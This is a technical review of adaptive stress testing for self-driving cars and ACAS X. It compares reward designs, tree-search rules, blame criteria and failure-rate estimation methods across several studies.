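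Sensor errors also make it harder to assign blame. Corso and colleagues give an example of a useful failure in which the car never stops for a pedestrian who walks out in front of it, and they attribute this to sensor noise. RSS evaluates the car using the true positions, while the driving software responds to measurements that the adversary has altered. Fixing the failure may therefore require a better sensor rather than better driving software. The failure may also be unrealistic, because the search drew noise values only from 0 to 1, so errors could push a measurement in only one direction.

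Using a share of time steps also makes blame depend on when the simulation starts. If a car ignores a pedestrian for the last second before impact, *f*_imp is 25% in a four-second run and 10% in a ten-second run. With a threshold of 20%, only the shorter run counts as a failure. A more direct test would replay the same disturbances with a car that brakes as the rules require and check whether the collision still happens.

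RSS divides collisions into those the car is responsible for and all others, but a developer may also want tests that gradually become harder. Wang, Ma and Lai (2026) argue in *Generating Test Cases for Autonomous Vehicles With Controllable Levels of Difficulty* that existing methods cannot systematically regulate the difficulty of tests.

### A bonus for dissimilar paths

To reduce repetition, Corso and colleagues reward a failing path for differing from earlier failures. Their method divides each path into *n* parts and calculates the average position in each part. If *c*₁ⁱ and *c*₂ⁱ are these positions for part *i* of two paths, the dissimilarity of the paths is

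*D* = (1/*n*) × (sum of the distances between *c*₁ⁱ and *c*₂ⁱ)

If two paths have three parts each, and the matching positions are 1, 2 and 6 metres apart, *D* is 3 metres. The reward for a failure is then γ times its average dissimilarity from the best failures found so far, where γ is a weight the tester sets. The other rewards stay the same.

They tested this bonus with tree search in the scene with two cars and two pedestrians. The cars start 20 and 37 metres before the crossing, and the one behind is slightly faster. Each search had the same number of iterations and returned 25 failures.

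| Type of failure | Ordinary reward | With the dissimilarity bonus |
|---|---|---|
| Car comes too close to a pedestrian | 0 | 4 |
| Pedestrian comes too close to a car | 25 | 15 |
| Second car comes too close to the first | 0 | 6 |

With the bonus, the search found two kinds of failure that the ordinary search had missed, and both point to possible faults in the cars' driving. But 15 of the 25 failures still involved a pedestrian approaching a car, because the bonus rewards difference regardless of who is to blame. The results also come from one set of failures per reward, so it is unclear how much they would vary if the searches were repeated.

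*Finding Diverse Failure Scenarios in Autonomous Systems Using Adaptive Stress Testing* (Du and Driggs-Campbell, December 2019) describes a related tree-search method that also adds knowledge about driving to the reward. The researchers reported more varied and relevant failures at a pedestrian crossing than with ordinary AST. Both had worked on the earlier study and the scenario was similar, so this is not independent confirmation.

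Collisions with different paths can have the same cause. If one pedestrian walks into a stopped car from the left and another from the right, their paths are far apart, but a developer learns the same thing from both collisions. The measure can also miss important differences. Two cars that travel the same straight stretch at constant speeds of 20 and 40 km/h have nearly the same average positions in each part, so their dissimilarity is close to zero even though one impact is much more severe.

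A path would also earn a smaller bonus once the search has found several similar ones, so the average returns in the tree combine rewards from different stages of the search. The printed formula is undefined for the first failure because it divides by the number of failures already found.

The weight γ matters too, because it sets the trade-off between variety and likelihood. If γ is 10, a dissimilarity of 3 metres adds 30 points to the reward. If the rewards for the disturbances were true log-probabilities, those 30 points would be enough to rank a path above one almost ten trillion times as likely. Instead of adding variety to the reward, a tester could group the failures by type after the search and keep the most likely one in each group, but this only helps if the search finds more than one type.

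Corso and colleagues left combining their two rewards for later work. Cai, Bai and colleagues (2025) have since combined RSS with dynamic time warping in *Adversarial Stress Test for Autonomous Vehicle via Series Reinforcement Learning Tasks*. Dynamic time warping compares two sequences after stretching or compressing them in time, so it is also insensitive to some differences in speed.

### Dangerous moments labelled by people

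A tester can also ask people which moments look dangerous. Du and Driggs-Campbell (2023), in *Adaptive Failure Search Using Critical States from Domain Experts*, used such judgements to guide tree search on a three-lane highway with 40 vehicles. The system under test was a neural network that had learned to drive fast while avoiding collisions.

At each step, the adversary chose one of five manoeuvres for each of the eight vehicles nearest the car: change lanes to the left or right, accelerate, brake or do nothing. This gives 5⁸ = 390,625 combinations. Drivers respond to each other, so a disturbance model would need a probability for each combination in each situation. Du and Driggs-Campbell consider such a model infeasible in many cases. Assigning the same probability to every combination would make all paths of the same length equally likely, so their log-probabilities could not be used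 to rank them.

They first tried replacing likelihood with the driving network's estimates of how good each manoeuvre is. A state counted as critical if the best manoeuvre was much better than the average one. This measure can be misleading. A car following another at a safe distance, with vehicles on both sides, has only one good option, so the state counts as critical although nothing is wrong. If a crash is unavoidable, all options are about equally bad, so the state does not count as critical.

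In the second version, people labelled simulated states as dangerous or safe, and the researchers trained a second network to predict the labels. This network gives slightly different answers each time it runs, so its predictions have a mean μ and a variance σ². The reward at each step before the end is

(1 − σ²)βμ + σ²*h*

where β is a weight and *h* is a simple measure based on the distance to the vehicle ahead. The idea is to rely less on the network when its answers vary. But its answers lie between 0 and 1, so their variance cannot exceed 0.25. Even when the network is as uncertain as possible, its prediction keeps three quarters of its weight.

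Du and Driggs-Campbell used RSS to judge the failures that the search found. The reward based on human labels increased the share of improper steps in searches from two initial states. In one of them, the median was 32%, compared with 21% for the distance measure alone. The reward based on the driving network's estimates gave only a slight improvement. This is good evidence that human labels can direct a search towards bad driving, but the comparison doesn't include the original likelihood reward.

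The labels also favour crashes that follow a long period of danger, because each dangerous step can earn the adversary up to β, while the collision itself earns 0 and ends the run. A crash after 20 steps of following other cars too closely would rank above one where the car drives well and then makes a single fatal mistake. The label "dangerous" doesn't identify who created the danger. The paper's title refers to domain experts, but Du and Driggs-Campbell don't report how many people labelled the states or what expertise they had.

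### A crowded highway

Trinh, Luu and colleagues (2024), in *A novel framework for adaptive stress testing of autonomous vehicles in highways*, addressed traffic with many vehicles without using human labels. They simulated 40 vehicles on a four-lane road with a speed limit of 90 km/h, and searched for failures using deep reinforcement learning. The system under test was a driving formula that can change lanes and accounts for vehicles behind it. It receives exact information about the surrounding vehicles, so the test doesn't cover sensor errors.

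Their reward relies on time to collision, the time until two vehicles would touch if they continued as they are. At each step before the end, the adversary earns

λΦ + (1 − λ)Ψ

where Φ is higher when neighbouring vehicles are close to hitting the car under test, and Ψ is higher when those neighbours keep a safe distance from other traffic. The weight λ sets the balance between the two.

To calculate Φ, the program gives each neighbour a score of 1 if its time to collision is at or below a threshold, and otherwise the threshold divided by the time to collision. It then takes the logarithm of the average score. With a threshold of 2 seconds, a neighbour 4 seconds from a collision scores 0.5, and one 20 seconds away scores 0.1. Trinh and colleagues call these scores collision probabilities, but they are rescaled times, so a score of 0.5 doesn't mean a 50% chance of a crash.

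The researchers chose λ = 0.8 because it produced the mix of crashes closest to California's records for automated vehicles. In those records, 52% of crashes were rear-end and 26% involved a lane change, compared with 56% and 22% in the simulation. The mismatch was 7.4 percentage points at λ = 0.5, 10.5 at 0.6 and 6.0 at 0.8. This irregular pattern suggests that chance plays a part, which makes the choice of 0.8 less certain.

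The comparison also depends on how Trinh and colleagues group the crashes. The 56% covers 611 crashes in which a vehicle hits the car under test from behind in the same lane. It appears to leave out another 296 in which the car under test collides with a vehicle ahead of it in the same lane. People usually call those rear-end crashes too, and including them would raise the share to as much as 83%.

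A more basic objection to this kind of calibration is that a reward adjusted to reproduce old types of crash could lead the search away from new ones. Stress testing should show how a particular system fails, and a new system may fail in ways that earlier automated cars did not.

With λ = 0.8, the search found 1,087 crashes, compared with 665 when it used a reward based on log-probability. It also found more high-speed crashes, with the largest share at 72 to 90 km/h, while most crashes found with the log-probability reward were at 36 to 54 km/h. But that reward was a weak baseline because, like the first AST reward from 2015, it gave minus infinity to every run without a crash and did not include miss distance. The experiment therefore shows that guidance helps, but not that time to collision guides the search better than miss distance.

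The training settings probably increased the advantage of giving a reward at every step. Trinh and colleagues used a discount factor of 0.8, which reduces even a final penalty of 10,000 to less than 1 when it is more than about 40 steps away.

The second part of the reward should stop other vehicles from crashing into each other. The next table shows how often such crashes accompanied a collision with the car under test.

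| Weight λ | All crashes found | With a crash between other vehicles | Without one |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (only the safety of other traffic) | 766 | 11 (1.4%) | 755 |
| 0.8 (both) | 1,087 | 223 (20.5%) | 864 |
| 1 (only closeness to the car) | 888 | 238 (26.8%) | 650 |

The paper gives 22.01% for the middle row, but 223 of 1,087 is 20.5%. With the chosen weight, about one crash in five still involves a pile-up among the other vehicles. Excluding those leaves 864 crashes for the combined reward, only 14% more than the 755 found by considering the safety of other traffic alone.

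The reward doesn't depend on who is to blame for a crash. Vehicles following in the same lane caused 56% of the crashes, an improvement on the 66% under the log-probability reward. But without the RSS distances or a similar rule, the tester can't tell whether the car braked unreasonably or the driver behind followed too closely.

### One searched vehicle in Hong Kong traffic

In March 2026, Li, Deng and Sun returned to tree search in *Map-Agnostic And Interactive Safety-Critical Scenario Generation via Multi-Objective Tree Search*. They imported street maps of four accident-prone areas of Hong Kong into SUMO, an open-source traffic simulator that can save and restore its state. The adversary controls the steering and acceleration of one vehicle, and all the others follow a standard traffic model and react to it.

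Their reward has three parts:

- The collision term rewards crashes and includes a bonus for new kinds.
- The comfort term penalises strong acceleration, sharp turns and distance from the centre of the lane.
- The safety term penalises short times to collision and situations in which a vehicle would have to brake hard to avoid a crash.

The safety term works partly against the collision term, because the time to collision falls to zero before every crash. If the penalty applies at each step, a slow approach to a crash accumulates more of it than a sudden swerve does. The term could then favour abrupt crashes, although it is meant to make crashes realistic. Li, Deng and Sun don't report the weights of the three parts, so the size of this effect is unclear.

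They also changed the selection rule. Early in the search, the algorithm uses the usual upper confidence bound, which adds an exploration bonus to the average return. At deeper nodes, or once a node and all its children have enough visits, it switches to a lower confidence bound:

average return − *c* × √(ln *N* / *n*)

Subtracting the bonus makes the algorithm prefer manoeuvres with many good results over those with only a few. In this invented example, *N* is 55 and *c* is 0.3.

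| Manoeuvre | Runs | Average return | Upper bound | Lower bound |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brake hard | 50 | 0.60 | 0.68 | 0.52 |
| Swerve left | 5 | 0.70 | 0.97 | 0.43 |

The upper bound selects the swerve, to learn more about it, while the lower bound selects braking. The researchers call the second choice risk-averse, but the risk is a poor return for the adversary, not a crash. Switching to the lower bound suits a search for crashes that occur reliably. It is less suitable for finding the single best path, because the search may never retry a manoeuvre that gave poor results at first.

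Over 2,000 runs, 85% of the searches with the full reward found a collision, compared with 75.6% without the comfort and safety terms. Searches with the full reward also found more distinct collisions, averaging 428 per run compared with 381. So the penalties for unrealistic driving did not make collisions harder to find in this test. When the searched vehicle followed the standard traffic model instead, no collisions happened. The variety of the collisions is less certain because the researchers don't define what makes a collision distinct. If a small change in steering is enough, many of the 428 could be near copies.

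The 85% measures how often the search succeeded, although the paper calls it a failure rate. An adversary that picks dangerous manoeuvres, and has many attempts at each, will find collisions far more often than they occur in traffic. With more computation, the percentage would probably rise even if the vehicles drove exactly as before.

The test also has no separate driving system whose failures an engineer could study. The search controls the adversary, and the vehicles that collide with it all run the standard traffic model. With the full reward, the adversary mostly chose hard braking, which suggests that many of the collisions happened because a following vehicle couldn't stop in time. To test real driving software, an engineer could have the software control one of the vehicles near the adversary and count only collisions involving that vehicle.

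Compared with using upper bounds throughout, switching to lower bounds roughly halved the penalty for acceleration along the road, from 107 to 52, and reduced the penalty for sharp turns from 50 to 29. The researchers also say that their method leads to greater total distance and higher carbon dioxide emissions than the baselines, which they treat as signs of more complex traffic. Their table supports this for distance, which increased by about 2%. But emissions were 11% lower with the switch than with upper bounds alone, at 29.9 kilograms against 33.7. They were higher only when compared with ordinary simulated traffic, which produced 26.2 kilograms. Emissions are also a weak measure of complexity, because harsh acceleration burns more fuel even on an empty road.

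### Penalties in place of a disturbance model

The highway and Hong Kong studies both replace a disturbance model with hand-set penalties. These are easier to obtain than data on how often drivers behave in a certain way, and they can exclude absurd manoeuvres. But Lee and colleagues developed AST to find the most likely failures, and a penalty for uncomfortable or unsafe driving does not measure how likely that driving is.

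How comfortable a maneuver is often doesn't match how likely it is. Few drivers run a red light at a steady 40 km/h, but the comfort term doesn't penalize the adversary for it, because the car doesn't brake, turn or leave the lane. The term does heavily penalize braking hard when the light changes, which happens every day.

The Hong Kong results show a similar mismatch. Ordinary traffic scored −100 on emergency braking, where higher is better, while the collision scenarios scored −51 with the switch and −88 without it. Ordinary traffic also scored worse on time to collision than the collision scenarios found with the switch. If these measures reflected realism, traffic undisturbed by the adversary should have scored best.

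Penalties also make it harder to compare failures. If the rewards are log-probabilities, a difference of 4.5 between two collisions means one is about 90 times as likely as the other. With hand-set penalties, the same difference might represent one sharp turn, and doubling a weight can reverse the two collisions' ranking. The tester also loses the upper bound that the most likely failure places on the probability of any other single failure path.

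A disturbance model is only better if it is accurate. Koren and colleagues' original model made it almost impossible for a pedestrian to stop suddenly, so its "most likely" collision was misleading too. Moss and colleagues learned the distribution of sensor errors from simulated data instead of setting its values by hand. Learning how drivers respond to each other is harder because their choices depend on many other vehicles.

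A tester who has to use penalties can still check what they imply about likelihood. Subtracting a penalty *C* from the return is equivalent to using a disturbance model with probability proportional to *e*^(−*C*), if the constant of proportionality is the same in every state. For example, if each m/s² of braking adds 1 point to the penalty, the tester is assuming that braking at 8 m/s² is about 400 times rarer than braking at 2 m/s², because *e*⁶ is about 403. The tester can check whether this is roughly true in recorded traffic and adjust the penalty weight to fit.

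## What a found failure, or a search without one, says about safety

When AST finds a collision in a simulator that replays exactly, it proves that the driving software can fail in that simulator, however many safe runs came before. An engineer can then change the software and run the same disturbances again. Avoiding the collision this time is only weak evidence of a repair, because braking slightly earlier can turn one collision into a near miss without removing the fault. A new search on the changed software is a better test.

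A found failure may apply to more than one initial state. Warner and colleagues trained AST on one cut-in manoeuvre, then tested it without retraining at cut-in distances 5 metres longer and 5 metres shorter. All 100 runs at each distance ended in a collision. They also used principal component analysis, a way to find common patterns in data, to reduce 300 failures to three typical patterns of position error. These patterns reproduced collisions in the same scenario and similar ones. A pattern is more useful to a developer than a single path because it suggests what the failures have in common.

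### Why a path's density is not a failure rate

The figure of 5.3 × 10⁻¹⁸ that Lee and colleagues report for one ACAS X encounter is a probability density, not a probability, so it can't be read as a collision rate. Read that way, it would mean one collision in about 190 quadrillion encounters, whereas large simulation studies at Lincoln Laboratory found a near mid-air collision (NMAC) rate of about 1.7 in 10,000 for a later version of ACAS X.

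Both figures can be right because the density describes one exact sequence of pilot commands, while a failure rate is the total probability of all the paths that end in failure. Any exact sequence is extremely unlikely, including the safe ones. In 100 tosses of a fair coin, for example, each sequence has a probability of about 8 × 10⁻³¹, but the chance of getting at least 60 heads is 2.8% because so many sequences contain that many. When disturbances are continuous, the failure rate depends on how wide the range of failing paths is, as well as on the density of the most likely one.

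In a highway-stopping scenario, Moss and colleagues report an average log-density of 1.18 for the most likely collisions that tree search found. This corresponds to a density of about 3.3, which is too large to be a probability.

Even with true probabilities, the most likely path can give the wrong impression. Suppose that a developer compares two versions of the same driving software:

| | Version A | Version B |
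|---|---|---|
| Most likely failing path | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 10,000 |
| Other failing paths | None | 500, each 1 in 50,000 |
| Total probability of failure | 0.1% | 1.01% |

Version B fails ten times as often as the other version, even though its most likely failure is one-tenth as likely. Comparing only the most likely failures would therefore make version B look safer. Preventing only its most likely path would remove about 1% of its failures. If the other 500 paths have the same cause, fixing that cause would remove almost all of them.

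### Why the search's success rate is not a failure rate

The share of an adversary's runs that end in a collision is also easy to mistake for a failure rate. Moss and colleagues call it a biased probability of failure. They ran random sampling and tree search on six scenarios with the same simple driving formula, using five random seeds for each test.

| Scenario | Random runs with a collision | Tree-search runs with a collision |
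|---|---|---|
| Highway merging | 0.16% | 10.1% |
| Crossing an intersection | 0.54% | 34.1% |
| Highway stopping | 2.2% | 8.6% |
| Head-on turn at a T-junction | 3.2% | 17.1% |
| Left turn at a T-junction | 10.6% | 74.9% |
| Pedestrian crossing | 18.9% | 69.7% |

No fixed factor converts the random-sampling column into the tree-search column. Tree search raised the rate 63-fold at the intersection but only fourfold for highway stopping. The intersection ranked second lowest under random sampling and third highest under tree search, although the exact tree-search order is uncertain because the results vary so much between seeds. Only the random-sampling column estimates how often the car would fail under the disturbance model.

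The success rate also depends on how the tester sets up the search, even when the driving software doesn't change. When Moss and colleagues replaced random rollouts with learned ones, the rate for highway stopping rose from 7.5% to between 98% and 100%. In the tests of the commercial truck, Warner and colleagues raised one training setting, the learning rate, from 0.0003 to 0.001, and the success rate fell from 96% to 3%.

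Moss and colleagues still use the success rate as one of seven measures in a risk score, together with the impact speeds of the collisions found. They gave the three measures of how easily a car fails and how likely it is to fail ten times the weight of the speed measures. With these weights, the planner with the lowest overall risk score of the three they compared had an average impact speed more than twice that of either of the others. The score can help a developer compare cars under the same search, but it does not estimate how often each would crash or how severe its crashes would be.

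### What an unsuccessful search means

A search that finds no failure may have missed one, or none may have been reachable. Lee and colleagues were unsure which was true of 82 of their two-aircraft encounters. The guarantee that tree search eventually converges doesn't settle this, because every real search has to stop at some point.

A search can easily stop too soon to find a failure. In the highway-merging scenario, Moss and colleagues' tree search needed 292 runs on average to find its first collision. A tester who stopped after 100 runs would often have found nothing, although collisions were possible.

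A search that finds no failure is more reassuring when the search is more likely to find failures that exist. *On the Need for a Statistical Foundation in Scenario-Based Testing* (2025) uses a similar quantity, the bug detection rate, which is the chance that a generated test reveals a failure. Suppose a developer initially thinks there is a 50% chance that a failure is reachable. An unsuccessful search lowers that chance to 9% if the search finds 90% of reachable failures, but only to 44% if it finds 20%. Nobody knows in advance what percentage of reachable failures AST will find in a new system.

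A tester could estimate how likely the search is to find an existing fault by planting known faults in the software, such as a delay before braking, and counting how many the search finds. The estimate would be too high if the planted faults were easier to trigger than real ones.

If 2,000 independent random runs produce no collision, as in the truck tests, the tester can say with 95% confidence that the collision rate in that scenario is below 0.15%. This bound holds only for the simulator and disturbance model used. 2,000 AST runs without a collision give no such bound, because the adversary doesn't draw its runs independently from the disturbance model. Collisions that are rare in ordinary operation can also be easy for an adversary to provoke, as they were in the truck tests.

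### Comparison with formal verification

Formal verification can prove that a failure is impossible, which no finite number of sampled runs can do for continuous disturbances. A model checker examines every state and path in a mathematical model, while a theorem prover tries to derive the safety rule from the model's assumptions. If either method proves the rule, it holds throughout the model. If a theorem prover finds no proof, the rule may still be true, so the result is as inconclusive as a search that finds no failure.

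The guarantee from formal verification covers only the model that was verified. Lee and colleagues note that researchers often simplify a large system or verify only part of it, citing studies of ACAS X as examples. AST could test the compiled ACAS X program but could not prove it safe.

A developer can use each method to check the other. If a proof rules out a collision that AST then finds in the full simulator, the simplified model must have left out something important. If verification produces a counterexample, the developer can start a tree search from the same initial state to see whether the full program also fails.

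### Combining tree search with a rate estimate

Importance sampling can estimate a failure rate from far fewer runs than random sampling needs. The tester draws paths from a proposal distribution in which failures are more common. Each failing path receives the weight *p*/*q*, where *p* is its probability under the disturbance model and *q* its probability under the proposal. The estimated failure rate is the sum of these weights divided by the total number of runs.

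A tester cannot apply these weights directly to runs from MCTS-SA, because the selection rule always takes the highest-scoring seed instead of drawing one from a known distribution. But a path the tree search found can help build the proposal.

The pedestrian in the earlier example makes three moves, and at each step walks on with probability 0.9, hurries with probability 0.09 or stops with probability 0.01. Suppose tree search has found the collision "hurry, walk on, stop". At each step, the proposal picks the move from that sequence with probability 0.8 and each of the other two moves with probability 0.1.

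| Collision | *p* | *q* | Weight *p*/*q* | Expected number in 1,000 runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hurry, walk on, stop | 0.00081 | 0.512 | 0.00158 | 512 |
| Hurry, stop, stop | 0.000009 | 0.064 | 0.00014 | 64 |

If these are the only possible collisions, the weights add up to about 0.819. Dividing by 1,000 gives the correct failure rate, 0.000819. Random sampling would produce less than one collision on average in the same number of runs.

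Now suppose that "walk on, hurry, hurry" also ends in a collision, but the tree search missed it. This path has a probability of 0.00729, so the true failure rate is about 0.0081. In 1,000 runs, the proposal produces the path once on average, but there is a 37% chance that it never does. If it never does, the estimate will be about ten times too low.

*Scalable Importance Sampling in High Dimensions with Low-Rank Mixture Proposals* (2025) states the basic requirement that the proposal be able to produce every kind of failure. The example meets this requirement and can still go wrong. *Enhanced Importance Sampling through Latent Space Exploration in Normalizing Flows* (2025) warns that a poor proposal can make the weights highly variable and that the method can miss some kinds of failure altogether.

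One protection is to draw some runs from the original disturbance model. *Measuring Five-Nines Reliability* (2026) uses this technique, called defensive sampling, to estimate how often language models make rare errors. If half the runs at the crossing come from the disturbance model, the missed collision appears about four times in 1,000 runs, the chance of never seeing it falls below 2%, and no run's weight can exceed 2.

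The tester also needs to know how far to trust the result. *Importance Sampling for Statistical Certification of Viable Initial Sets* (2026) proposes an estimator with finite-sample guarantees, which bound the likely error for a given number of runs.

Real driving tests are harder than the example because the weights multiply over many steps. If *p* is 1.1 times *q* at every step, the weight after 100 steps is almost 14,000. The tester must also be able to set the disturbances directly, which is impossible if the simulator accepts only seeds.

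Another option is to sample the whole range of failures. Diffusion-based failure sampling (DiFS), the second method Warner and colleagues tried on the truck, starts with 500 random runs and keeps the 30% that came closest to a collision. It trains a generative model on these, draws new disturbances from the model, and repeats. A tester could add failures from a tree search to the training data, but too many copies of one failure would make the samples less varied.

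On the truck, DiFS found more varied collisions, while AST tended to converge on one pattern. DiFS also had the higher average log-density, −1,491 compared with −2,870 for AST, although AST is meant to find the most likely failure. These sums stop at the collision, so differences in path length may account for part of the gap. Computing cost about 2 cents per collision for AST and 52 cents for DiFS.

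### From the simulator to the road

A failure rate estimated in simulation can still differ from the rate on the road. *Exiting the Simulation* (2022) distinguishes errors of commission, where a simulator includes features that don't match reality, from errors of omission, where it leaves out something important. An error of commission can create a false failure, such as a collision caused by an unrealistic camera image, while an error of omission can hide a real failure.

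In *Formal Scenario-Based Testing of Autonomous Vehicles* (2020), Fremont, Kim and colleagues replayed simulated tests with a real automated car. They built a detailed virtual copy of a test track in Concord, California, and simulated the car turning right while a pedestrian crossed, hesitated and walked on. The tests varied when the pedestrian started, how far they walked before hesitating and how long they hesitated. On the real track, a moving dummy replaced the pedestrian.

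Five of the eight cases that were unsafe in simulation (62.5%) were also unsafe on the track, and one of them ended in a collision. Of the cases that were safe in simulation, 93.3% were also safe on the track. An unsafe track run was therefore about nine times as likely after an unsafe simulation as after a safe one, so simulation gave a useful but imperfect warning. With only eight runs, the true share of simulated failures that also occur on the track could plausibly be anywhere from about 25% to 90%.

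These results may not apply to failures found by AST. Fremont and colleagues drew their cases from simple ranges, while AST searches for the highest reward. If a simulator error makes collisions easier, the search will tend to exploit it, so a larger share of its failures may be false. AST paths are also harder to reproduce physically. A dummy can follow a straight line with one pause but may not be able to copy 100 small changes in acceleration. A track test cannot recreate a chosen sensor error without altering the car's data.

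Recorded driving offers a cheaper check. In *Querying Labelled Data with Scenario Programs for Sim-to-Real Validation*, Kim, Shenoy and colleagues (2021) describe the failing scenario in a formal language and search labelled sensor recordings for matching moments. The tester then runs the software on those moments to see whether it still fails. This can show that synthetic images caused a perception failure, but a rare scenario may have no match in the recordings. Like the lidar scenes in the rain tests, recordings also cannot confirm a collision that depends on how other road users respond.

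### How developers choose tests now

In aviation, results from adaptive stress testing (AST) contributed to the evidence for certifying ACAS X. Separate studies measured how often near mid-air collisions (NMACs) still occurred. One covered about 75 million encounters and found 17% fewer NMACs with ACAS X than with TCAS, a figure that could not have come from the AST results alone.

Carmakers also use methods that estimate failure rates. Song, Nouri and colleagues (2026), in *From Research to Practice*, worked with 21 practitioners at a long-established automotive company, who said they already used techniques like subset simulation and Markov chain Monte Carlo. Subset simulation splits a rare failure into more common stages. For example, if one run in ten comes within 5 metres of another vehicle, one in ten of those comes within 2 metres, and one in ten of those ends in a collision, the collision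 rate is 1 in 1,000. Markov chain Monte Carlo makes small random changes to runs that have reached one stage to find runs that reach the next. Practitioners warned that such methods work poorly when scenarios have many variables, which is also a problem for tree search.

Song and colleagues reviewed 17 papers with these practitioners, and 16 of them proposed ways to generate critical scenarios. None of the methods was a tree search. This is weak evidence about its use in industry, because the review covered one company and selected papers on end-to-end systems, in which a neural network handles most of the path from sensor data to driving decisions. The practitioners' comments are more informative:

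- They preferred realistic scenarios, and several doubted that the methods guaranteed them.
- They found tests near the limit of what a car can physically avoid highly valuable, because differences between systems show most clearly there.
- They thought that a pedestrian trained to cause collisions could be useful, but they were not using one.
- Many of their scenarios came from recorded drives that they could not freely modify.

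AST's likelihood term addresses the first concern if the disturbance model is accurate. The last concern is a practical obstacle, because an adversary must be able to change what other road users do.

The truck study shows that a company can connect AST to commercial driving software. Three of Warner's co-authors work at Torc Robotics, which develops self-driving trucks. The paper describes the study as the first use of AST on a commercial planner, so it is not evidence that companies routinely use AST to approve software.

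Zhang and colleagues explain that the safety standard ISO/PAS 21448 concerns harm that arises when a system works as designed but its design has limits. Glare that hides a vehicle from a camera is a triggering condition in the standard's terms. AST could search for such conditions, but it could not show that it had found them all.

Some developers can also measure completeness by how much of the driving software their tests execute. In *SafePlanner*, Kim, Han and colleagues (2026) tested the planner in Baidu's Apollo with guided fuzzing, which repeatedly changes the most promising tests. They based 32 traffic behaviours on another standard, ISO 34502. In 20,635 tests they found 520 hazardous behaviours, which they traced to 15 root causes. They repaired four of these causes, which removed the resulting problems without apparent side effects.

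The tests executed 84% of the planner's functions but only 63% of the possible outcomes of its decisions. A tester with access to the source code could measure both percentages during a tree search. If the search found no failure but never ran the code for an emergency stop, the tester would know that this code still needed testing.
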